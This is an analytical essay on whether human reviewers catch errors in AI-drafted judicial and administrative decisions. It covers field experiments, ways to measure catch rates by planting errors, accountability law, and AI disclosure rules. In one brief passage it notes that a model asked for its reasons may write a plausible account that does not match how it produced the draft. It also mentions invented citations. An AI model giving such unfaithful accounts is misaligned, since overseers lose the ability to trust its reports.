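The largest experiment on judges has the best data on what they ask a model to do, though it did not measure whether they catch errors. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and links its answers to the passages it found. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received the chatbot and training in using it, another received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology,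 and a control group received only the general course.

Districts with more trained JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly. The quality of judges' written opinions did not fall. When GPT compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment, it chose the later one about 59% of the time for judges with the chatbot and the training, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked some of these comparisons blind. Their pooled view matched GPT's choice 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the two lawyers agreed with each other.

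This is encouraging evidence that judges can work faster without an obvious fall in quality, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes. A litigant who loses because of a subtle error may not appeal, and may find a well-written judgment more convincing than a clumsy one. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet observe how often higher courts reverse the judgments, because reversals take years in Pakistan. Readers who compare only the text of two opinions also cannot tell that one left out a witness.

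The chat logs are more directly relevant to quiet delegation. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have settled the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges handed over substantive work by asking what the right decision was, or by asking for reasoning or an order without contributing much themselves. This last figure is a share of prompts, not cases, and a judge might ask what to decide and then reject the answer. But it comes from logs of real judges working on real cases, so it doesn't depend on what they would admit in a survey.

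Training shifted the judges towards summarizing and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. But it also made them use the chatbot far more, submitting about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had access without the specific training. Unless the share of these risky prompts fell by nearly 90%, trained judges sent more of them in total.

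### What a 98% approval rate can hide

An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors will usually start with the figure it already has, the share of drafts that they approve unchanged. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer changes 20 and approves the other 980. The approval rate is 98%. If all 20 changes correct a wrong draft, then

catch rate = wrong drafts corrected ÷ all wrong drafts = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

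and 30 wrong decisions go out. The review has improved matters, since without it there would have been 50. But the approval rate would be the same for a perfect reviewer with a better model, and for a careless reviewer with a worse one.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Changes that corrected an error | Approval rate | Catch rate | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 of 20 | 98% | 100% | 0 |
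| 50 | 20 of 20 | 98% | 40% | 30 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 98% | 20% | 40 to 50 |
| 200 | 20 of 20 | 98% | 10% | 180 |

In the third row, the reviewer also changed ten drafts that were right. If those changes were harmless, the agency issues 40 wrong decisions. If every change made a right decision wrong, it issues 50, as many as it would have without the review, though it could truthfully report that a person had read every draft and made corrections.

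A low approval rate, like a high one, doesn't show whether reviewers catch wrong drafts. A reviewer who rewrites the first paragraph of every draft has an approval rate of zero but may still miss every wrong draft. The agency doesn't know how many drafts were wrong, and it can't find out by asking the reviewers who missed them.

### Planting errors on purpose

The agency can get that number by planting errors itself. It takes closed cases whose correct result it knows, alters the drafts in realistic ways and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. One draft might have a wrong date, another might omit a letter, and a third might reach the opposite result with plausible reasons. Reviewers know that the agency runs these tests but not which drafts are tests. A separate team removes every test draft before it can reach a claimant. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of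 passengers' bags.

If reviewers correct 16 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, but with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. If they correct 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%.

The result also gives an estimate of the errors that nobody saw. If reviewers corrected 20 genuine errors over the same period and they catch 40% of errors, there were probably about

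20 ÷ 0.40 = 50

genuine errors in total, so about 30 got through. With the smaller test, the range for the total runs from roughly 36 to 76. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. A test full of invented court cases would give a flattering catch rate in an office whose real problem is missing letters, so the agency should report the rate separately for each type of error. It should also include correct drafts from closed cases, to find out how often reviewers spoil a good decision.

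The same method can show whether reviewers check some claimants' files more carefully than others. If two files contain the same planted mistake and differ only in the claimant's name and background, reviewers who treat claimants alike should catch the mistake equally often in both.

Some agencies already have most of the material for such an experiment. Specialists removed faulty interview summaries from the Home Office's pilot. Those summaries contained real mistakes by the tool, and caseworkers could have reviewed them in a test on closed claims. Nevada could likewise have given referees the drafts from its trial runs on old appeals, including those known to be wrong, to test the review on which the whole process depends.

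### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Deciding before seeing the draft** is the most promising remedy in principle, but none of the experiments above tested it. The federal law clerk who wrote her own memo before asking an AI tool for one could compare the two. A referee could get part of that benefit with little effort by writing two lines after the hearing, giving the result and the main reason, before she opens the draft. She would then notice if the draft reached the opposite result. The note would help less with a false detail that supports the result she wrote down, and it would not help an official who knows the case only from a model's summary. A reviewer who first works through the file properly also loses much of the time saved, because the model then spares her only the writing.

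**Forced pauses** have weaker support. They would help if people followed bad advice mainly because they were in a hurry, but hurry does not seem to be the main cause. Shaw and Nave found that faulty advice lowered accuracy in their first experiment, which had no time pressure. When they added time pressure, overall performance changed, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Reviewers need time to check a long file, but a compulsory pause does not give a reviewer who thinks the draft is fine a reason to check it.

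**Highlighting uncertainty** might direct reviewers' attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. The closest evidence is on explanations of an AI's advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Highlights differ from explanations because they give readers a reason to doubt rather than agree. But readers may assume that unmarked passages are safe, and an omission leaves no passage to highlight. Warnings written by the model raise similar problems.

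A better-supported idea from the same review is that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so an agency can help reviewers catch errors by making verification easier. JudgeGPT does this by linking to its sources, while the Home Office's interview summaries made verification harder because they had no references to the transcript. However, links help reviewers check the claims in a draft, not notice a letter that the draft left out.

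**Training** has the most evidence, but the evidence is mixed. Twenty hours of it did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, but it does rule out training as a complete solution. Training clearly changed which tasks Pakistan's judges gave the model. Courses therefore seem better at steering people away from risky uses than at helping them spot a mistake in a finished draft. Feedback on actual mistakes may work better than lectures. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were paid for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This may have weakened the tendency to surrender but did not remove it. Most caseworkers never learn which of their decisions were wrong, and planting errors in the drafts they review would give them some of that feedback.

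**Second readers** look good on paper. If each of two reviewers catches 40% of errors independently, together they catch

1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64%

and the 30 wrong decisions in the example fall to 18. But two people who read the same persuasive draft are not independent. In the patient message experiment, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error, so a randomly chosen colleague would probably have missed it too. In Victoria, the child protection worker's manager was a second reader and signed off the passage about the doll. A second reader is worth more if she gets the file without the draft and reaches her own result, which costs about as much as deciding the case twice. An agency could afford that for a sample of cases, or for refusals that would be hard to undo.

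Experience also helps reviewers catch wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the advice was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation published in October 2026, a language model's risk estimates swayed senior trainees far less than junior ones, though only 20 trainees took part and they worked from written descriptions instead of images. These results suggest using experienced reviewers, but agencies tend to hire junior staff to clear a backlog, and a drafting tool makes it look as though junior staff can manage.

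### From the laboratory to a caseload

Some features of the experiments make reviewers look worse than they would be at work. No patient could die if a doctor missed the ketoacidosis in a simulation, and the puzzle solvers had no legal duty to anyone. A judge who signs a false order risks their reputation, as Wingate did. Officials also know their field, and a Nevada referee has heard the witnesses.

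Other features of these tests make reviewers look better than they would in practice. People tend to take more care when they know that researchers are watching. Errors were also more common in the tests (four drafts in 18, three cases in six, 12 mammograms in 40) than they would be in most offices. The clues were easier to find, too. The patient's description of the child's symptoms was a few lines long and sat next to the draft, while a caseworker may have to find one inconsistent date in a 50-page transcript. Caseload pressure also makes errors easier to miss in everyday work.

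PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* quotes Shaw's warning that showing people a fixed AI answer is different from letting them decide when and how to consult a live assistant. The live experiments apply better to someone who chooses to open a chatbot, like the intern in New Jersey. A referee who receives a draft with every appeal doesn't have that choice, so she is more like the doctors with the patient messages.

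An official who reviews long files quickly and never hears about her mistakes would probably catch a smaller share than the one third the doctors caught, while a judge who presided over the trial and knows what result she wants would probably catch more. These are extrapolations from 20 American doctors, and an agency shouldn't base a policy on them when it could test its own staff in a few weeks.

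### Better models and rarer errors

Biro and colleagues suspected that their doctors missed errors partly because most of the drafts were good, so that vigilance faded. Their experiment did not vary the number of errors and can't confirm this, but it fits the older idea that people monitor a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. If so, better models will lower the catch rate. They will also produce fewer errors to catch, and what matters to the people affected is the combination:

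wrong decisions sent out = wrong drafts × (1 − catch rate)

In the worked example, reviewers catch 40% of the 50 wrong drafts per 1,000, leaving 30 wrong decisions. If a new model makes only 10 errors per 1,000 and reviewers become so complacent that they catch 10% of them, 9 wrong decisions go out. Even with no review at all, the total would be 10. A smaller improvement in the model could make things worse, because if it produces 40 wrong drafts and reviewers catch 20% of them, 32 wrong decisions go out. In this example, a new model is certain to help only if it makes fewer than 30 errors per 1,000, since it would then do better without review than the old model did with it.

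Better models therefore help most claimants, but they make human review look inefficient. If each review takes 15 minutes, 1,000 drafts take 250 hours. Those hours produced 20 corrections with the old model, or one every 12.5 hours, but produce only one with the new model and its complacent reviewers. An agency seeing those figures will want to shorten each review, although the remaining errors may well take longer to catch. A strong model is less likely to invent a case than to apply the usual rule to an unusual person, and its reasons will read well. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

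Planted errors would help here as well, because reviewers would encounter mistakes more often. If 1% of real drafts are wrong and the agency adds test drafts equal to 2% of the workload, about three drafts in every hundred will contain an error. A reviewer who handles eight drafts a day would then receive a wrong one about once a week instead of once every two and a half weeks.

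## Who answers for a decision that a model drafted

If reviewers miss a large share of wrong drafts, some people will receive a decision signed by an official even though no official examined their case. In the cases so far, the people who had the power to decide, those who could permit the use of the software and those who bore the consequences of the mistake were often different.

| Case | Who held the power | Who permitted the tool | Who knew | Who bore the consequences |
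|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion | Judge Neals | Nobody; his chambers banned it | The intern | Both sides, who needed a new ruling |
| Mississippi order | Judge Wingate | Unclear | The law clerk, perhaps the judge | Wingate, who lost the case, and the plaintiffs, who must start again |
| Payalef's conviction | Judge Richeri | The province's highest court, for drafting | The judge | Payalef, whose appeal is still open |
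| Victorian report | The Children's Court | Nobody | The worker and some colleagues | The department, and the family whose details probably went into ChatGPT |
| Humanities grants | The agency's acting chair | Nobody entitled to | DOGE's officials | The grantees |
| Adé's refusal (AI's role disputed) | An immigration officer | The department, at least for summaries | The department, and Adé from a disclaimer | Adé |
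| Cigna's denials (no language model) | Medical directors | The company, against state law if the reporting is right | The company and its doctors | Patients, who got the bills |

The cases differed most in whether AI use was permitted. Richeri's court allowed drafting with AI and Neals's chambers banned it, but nobody can say for certain how much the model contributed in either place. The last column varies less, with the people affected bearing consequences in nearly every case and no developer known to have borne any.

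### Handing on a power to decide

Common-law courts start from the rule that a person named in legislation to make a decision may not delegate it. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that the named person could otherwise avoid responsibility that is properly theirs.

The leading American case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), concerned an order that the Secretary of Agriculture signed in June 1933, capping what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. He stated in the order that he had given "careful consideration of the entire record", but the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. Chief Justice Hughes held that a statement like the secretary's is not conclusive, since otherwise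 an official could satisfy the law "by mere assertion". Later courts quote his rule that "The one who decides must hear". Under that rule, staff may sift the evidence, but the official must consider it. The US Supreme Court left open whether the secretary could delegate this task to an assistant, but said that the assistant would then have to make the order too.

Under that rule, a signed but unread draft is invalid, but it is hard to prove that nobody read it. When the case came back, the secretary testified that he had "dipped into" a record of more than 10,000 pages, read the agents' briefs and accepted 180 findings by his staff, changing only some rates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court struck down the order, mainly because the officials who wrote the findings had also argued the government's side, and the agents never saw the findings until the order arrived.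 The justices also agreed that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if he gave the required hearing. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court went further and held that the lower court should not have let the agents question the secretary about how he had studied the record.

An official must weigh the evidence, but a claimant usually can't ask him whether he did. The Chubut tribunal's view of secret deliberation has much the same effect. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed such questioning where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and officials sometimes testify, as Fox and Cavanaugh did after McMahon found the government's record incomplete.

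The 1938 ruling is more useful for AI drafts than its language about mental processes suggests. It gave the agents a right to see and answer the proposed findings. A court can enforce that right without knowing what anyone was thinking. If Adé had seen the description of her job before the officer signed the refusal, she would have noticed the control panels at once.

British ministers nominally make far more decisions than they could read. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), courts have therefore treated a decision by an official in a minister's department as the minister's own. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that this is not delegation, because the official acts as the minister's alter ego. A department might argue that its software is part of the minister in the same way. Sales warns against assuming that it is, or that a statutory power to delegate to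 a person also covers a machine. The law could still move that way. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, describes how the rule against delegation has already become permissive.

When an asylum caseworker signs a model's draft without reading it, her signature already counts as the Home Secretary's, so Carltona doesn't need to cover the model. But someone could object that she never exercised the power. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. He says taking advice is lawful unless the adviser dictates the decision. He thinks a decision made with AI could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. An official who read only a summary would struggle to show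 the last of these. But a British court normally relies on the department's written account and rarely orders it to disclose documents or lets anyone question its witnesses. The department has a duty of candour, but it can't disclose that the caseworker didn't read the draft unless it knows.

### The letter that nobody read

An Australian court has considered whether a letter that no official read before it was sent counts as a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official keyed some details into a template system, which generated and sent a letter he had not read. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that supposedly included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later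 told him the letter was a mistake and refused to waive most of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the tax office's letter naturally meant that the payment would settle Pintarich's account. Two of them still ruled against him. They held that to decide to waive interest, an official must both reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. Celantano, the tax officer, had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

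Justice Kerr dissented. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong text and signs it without checking. In Kerr's view, that official has still made a decision, and the agency can't deny it by pointing to what the official meant to say. His colleagues thought such situations were unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted that, given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other.

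On the majority's test, a signed but unread draft may not be a decision. This helps the person affected if the draft refused her claim, because her application is still pending and she can insist that somebody consider it. But if the draft granted the claim, the agency can take the money back, and the agency has the evidence about whether anybody considered her case. Kerr's approach seems fairer because it holds the agency to what it sent.

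But the test doesn't fit rubber-stamping exactly, because Celantano meant to send a different letter, whereas an official who signs a stack of drafts means to adopt whatever is in them. A court might accept that as a conclusion, though a weak one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the trial judge had looked for more, namely some deliberation, assessment or analysis by the official.

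### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law with safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the rule to an €825 million fine for Uber.

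The most important ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked how the company had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score counted only as preparation, the law would leave applicants without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to provide one and the lender would be unable to.

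This reasoning could apply to many AI drafts. A draft refusal is closer to a decision than a score is, and a caseworker who adopts nearly every draft resembles a bank that follows nearly every score. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling also concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when one agency runs the model and employs the reviewer. It would be even harder to apply the ruling to a summary that contains neither a score nor a recommendation.

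In the SCHUFA case, the bank's dependence on a credit score was enough for the score to count as an automated decision. If a court applied the same test to drafts, the obvious evidence of dependence would be how often an agency approves them. That rate could mislead the court. An office that checks every draft and rarely finds a mistake would be treated like one that checks nothing, because both would approve nearly every draft.

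On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that people must get information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

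The British wording deals with a signed but unread draft more directly than the EU's does, because a person who signs without looking is not meaningfully involved. But the lack of meaningful involvement no longer makes most such decisions unlawful. It means only that the agency owed the claimant safeguards, which it probably didn't provide because it believed a person had decided. Agencies also lack settled advice on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO (2026) found evidence that organizations apply the concept inconsistently, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

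The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that help authorities decide on benefits or asylum claims, or help judges apply the law to facts. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

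The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" and pose no significant risk. The supplier of a tool that summarizes asylum interviews might well claim this exemption, although the EU's court did not accept that SCHUFA's scores were only preparatory.

### What a nominal signature can do

All these rules are weak when a person appears to have taken part, because the decision may then fall outside the rule or the organization may seem to have complied. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automation, and the British rules apply only where no human was meaningfully involved. An agency could satisfy much of the AI Act by giving a trained employee the power to override a draft, even if she had no time to read it. State laws that reserve insurance denials for clinicians have a similar weakness.

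EU data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that an organization can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, by fabricating human involvement. But a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful, and the records that might show it belong to the organization. The GDPR makes this worse, because a person's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" depends on the decision being automated, and she may need that information to show that it was.

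The GDPR also gives a partial answer, because it requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully, a principle the CJEU repeats in the SCHUFA ruling. A regulator could therefore ask an agency to prove that its reviewers take a real part in decisions, instead of asking a claimant to prove that they don't. Planting errors in drafts would supply good evidence. An agency could also run the opposite-draft test on closed cases, giving some reviewers a draft that grants the claim and others a draft that refuses it. If both groups sign equally often, the reviewers are not deciding the cases.

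### Is there an accountability gap?

Some people conclude from all this that nobody answers for a decision that a model drafted. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An official signs a harmful decision without examining it, so she can't explain it.
2. The model can't answer for it. It has no legal standing and nothing to lose, and if someone asks for its reasons, it may write a plausible account that doesn't match how it produced the draft.
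3. The developer knew nothing about the case, and the official's managers didn't choose the result.
4. Therefore nobody can properly be made to explain the decision, correct it or bear its consequences.

The obvious answer is that the official who signed the decision is fully responsible for it, and if she didn't read the draft, that is part of what she did wrong. A person who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by it, and Grassley applied the same principle to judges. McMahon held the government to ChatGPT's classifications without deciding whether Fox had read them.

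The reply works for correction and consequences but not for explanation, so there is a gap, but a narrower one than the argument claims. Each row of the table above names a person or body that could be held to the decision, even if in some cases nobody was. But an official who never weighed a case can't say why the claimant lost, though she can be punished for not weighing it. She can only invent reasons afterwards, which Sales notes British courts resist, or consider the case properly for the first time.

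In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish criticized the tendency to blame the nearest human operator when a complex automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She drew on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

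Elish's description fits a caseworker whose managers gave her a drafting tool and doubled her quota. It doesn't fit Fox or the Victorian child protection worker, who chose to use ChatGPT themselves. The view that the signer bears all the responsibility treats these people alike, which seems wrong. But Elish's argument shows only that other people share the responsibility, not that the signer has none. Holding one person responsible doesn't excuse the others. The law often holds an employee and an employer liable for the same harm, and a manager who set an impossible quota still shares the blame when a caseworker signs.

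In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight legitimizes flawed tools, because an agency can point to the reviewer whenever someone questions the software.

A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. Suppose caseworkers on their own get 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, while a tool gets 50 wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of the tool's errors, 30 wrong decisions still go out. Review has prevented 20 errors, but claimants are worse off than before the agency bought the tool. A rule requiring human review did harm if the agency bought the tool only because the rule made the purchase look safe, but it helped if the agency would have bought the tool anyway.

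Green would require agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. That is better than requiring a signature. Neither the British rules nor the AI Act clearly requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

### The employer's share and the developer's

The employer usually has more control than the person who signs, because it chooses the tool, the training and the number of cases per day. Data protection law places its main duties on the organization for that reason. Victoria's regulator believed the worker had probably misdescribed what went into ChatGPT, but still held the department responsible. That is hard on an employer whose staff hide what they do, but the department, unlike the family, could have blocked the site or issued a specific rule.

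A developer's responsibility depends on what it sold. OpenAI could not have known what Fox would ask or how he would use the answers, whereas a company that builds a tool for one kind of ruling, as Google did with Nevada, knows what the drafts are for. Nevada's contract set an accuracy standard, but a claimant who gets an inaccurate draft is not a party to it. The SCHUFA ruling might help a claimant in the same position in Europe, because it made the supplier of an influential score answerable as well as the bank.

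For general chatbots, the law mostly places responsibility on the user. Under the AI Act, an organization that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties for it. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, so customers are responsible for checking. New EU rules on defective products cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly refused benefit.

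That leaves developers with very little legal exposure for bad drafts, which is hard to fully justify because the developer, unlike a caseworker, can change how often a model guesses when it lacks information.

### What the affected person gets

A person who proves that nobody considered her case usually gets a new decision rather than the result she wanted. The stockyard agents won in the Supreme Court in 1936 and again in 1938. The secretary then reopened the case and in 1939 set rates at the same level as in the defective decision. The Supreme Court upheld those rates in 1941, which settled who would get the more than $500,000 that the lower court was holding. By then the agents had spent eleven years in the dispute.

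The refugee in Canada whose case depended on a nonexistent quotation also got a new hearing, but Pintarich did not. During the appeal, his lawyers tried to add arguments that the tax office had made a binding agreement or should be held to what its letter said. The court would not let them raise these arguments so late, though Kerr thought they had some merit.

Compensation is harder to obtain. The GDPR allows it for financial and non-financial harm, if the claimant can prove a breach. American judges are immune from damages for their rulings, so a litigant harmed by an invented citation in one can appeal but can't sue the judge.

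A new decision is worth more if the person making it works from the file and hasn't seen the model's draft. Otherwise the claimant may get the same model's reasoning with a different signature. Other claimants may also need new decisions if the model made the same mistake in their cases, but a court that sets aside one refusal doesn't normally order the agency to look for those cases.

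## Disclosure rules and what an affected person can find out

In January 2025, John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker who settles a dispute in place of a court because the parties' contract provides for it. LaPaglia suspected that his arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had used ChatGPT to write the award, but he had to rely on indirect evidence to argue this.

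LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award on three grounds. He argued that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, had combined LaPaglia's claim with those of 22 other people, and had refused to hear an expert report on Valve's market share.

### The evidence against the arbitrator

According to LaPaglia, Saydah told the parties during breaks in the hearing that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He also wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos Islands. The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. Saydah issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, on the day he was due to leave. That is quick, given that Christmas and New Year fell in between, but it is only about two pages a day, and Saydah had heard all the witnesses.

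LaPaglia also complained that the award contained facts that neither side had put in evidence. One was that the gaming platform Roblox offered "more mature content like horror elements". He took this for a hallucination because he believed Roblox was a children's game without horror. But users publish their own games on Roblox, and horror games are popular there, so the statement is roughly true. A more suspicious sentence dates a cloud gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft to "just last year", but the companies announced it in May 2019. A language model or a person could make this mistake by repeating an old article.

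The last piece of evidence was an answer from ChatGPT. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers gave it the paragraph about Roblox and asked whether a human or AI had written it. ChatGPT replied that the awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralizations suggested AI. This is very weak evidence, because ChatGPT can't look up what it has written for other users and could only guess from the text. The petition gives no figure for how often such guesses are right, and the faults ChatGPT listed are at least as typical of a hurried person as of a model. The clerk could have tested ChatGPT by asking the same question about awards written before it existed. If it had attributed those to AI as well, LaPaglia's lawyers would have known to leave its answer out of the petition.

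The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* quotes Valve's reply. Valve called ChatGPT's answer the "only purported evidence", but that description ignores the facts from outside the record. Valve also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyers for citing AI-invented cases, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

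On 9 December 2025, the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction because the dispute raised no question of federal law and did not meet the $75,000 threshold for other cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The judge therefore did not decide whether Saydah had used AI or whether it would have mattered. LaPaglia might have lost anyway, because federal law lets courts cancel awards only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to cancel an award.

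### California's rules for arbitrators, lawyers and judges

On 30 September 2026, California enacted a law that addresses complaints like LaPaglia's. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If this rule had applied and Saydah had taken the sentence about Sony from a chatbot, he would have had to show it to both sides first, and one of them might have noticed the date.

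Under this law, an arbitrator who asks a model to draft an award using only the evidence in the record does not have to tell the parties. He may be breaking the ban on delegation, but they are unlikely to find out. The section on arbitrators sets no penalty for a breach and does not provide that a breach voids the award. The American Arbitration Association, which supplied LaPaglia's arbitrator and opposed the bill, has broader guidance that arbitrators should disclose their use of AI tools to the parties.

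The same law requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use to the court for every document they submit. An earlier version would also have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for legislators. In the summer, legislators agreed to replace that clause with a requirement that the state's Judicial Council revisit its existing AI standard every two years. The final law requires the council to revisit the standard but sets no schedule.

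Under that standard, judges should "consider whether to disclose" generative AI if they use it to create content for the public. Judges therefore don't have to disclose AI use in a ruling, even though lawyers must disclose it in their briefs. There is some reason for the difference, since a judge has to know which citations to distrust, and an appeal court can review the judge's reasons. But the losing side needs to know what to check just as much as the judge does, and usually has only a few weeks to appeal.

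### What other courts tell the parties

The US federal courts also leave disclosure to the user. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate that, under the courts' interim guidance of July 2025, anyone who uses AI should consider whether to disclose it and to whom. The courts never published the guidance. As of September 2026, a 24-member task force had made 30 recommendations and expected to make more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Judge Rodriguez, who encourages his staff to use AI, helped found a private forum where judges can ask each other questions. He complained in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that "no one's providing us any guidance".

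Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to disclose AI use. Their guidance of October 2025, which EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces, treats AI use like other preparatory work, which judges are "not generally obliged" to describe. They must always read the underlying documents and take personal responsibility for whatever appears in their name, but a litigant has to trust that the judge did the reading. A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* set out how senior judges should introduce and oversee AI tools, but left the 2025 guidance in place.

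Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in ruling T-323 of 2024, on the judge who had included his ChatGPT exchange in a decision about an autistic child. It held that judges who use AI must make clear where and to what extent they used it. Under the Council of Europe's broader ethical charter of 2018, courts should clearly tell people if AI has already processed their case and let them object to this. But neither the charter nor UNESCO's guidelines for courts, which also call for transparency, are binding.

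Resolution 615 of 2025, issued by Brazil's National Council of Justice, lets judges who draft with generative AI choose whether to mention it in the ruling. But the court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

### Notices from agencies and employers

Government agencies in some countries have stricter duties than judges. Under French law, an agency that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must say so in the decision and explain the main rules of that processing on request. A fully automated decision without this statement is void. It is less clear whether a decision is "based on" an algorithm when an official signs a chatbot's draft. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions also covers systems that only support an official, and the duties it imposes depend on the system's likely impact.

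The EU's AI Act will require organizations to inform people when certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions about them. This requirement has been delayed until December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for those systems.

| Rule | What triggers disclosure | Who receives it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
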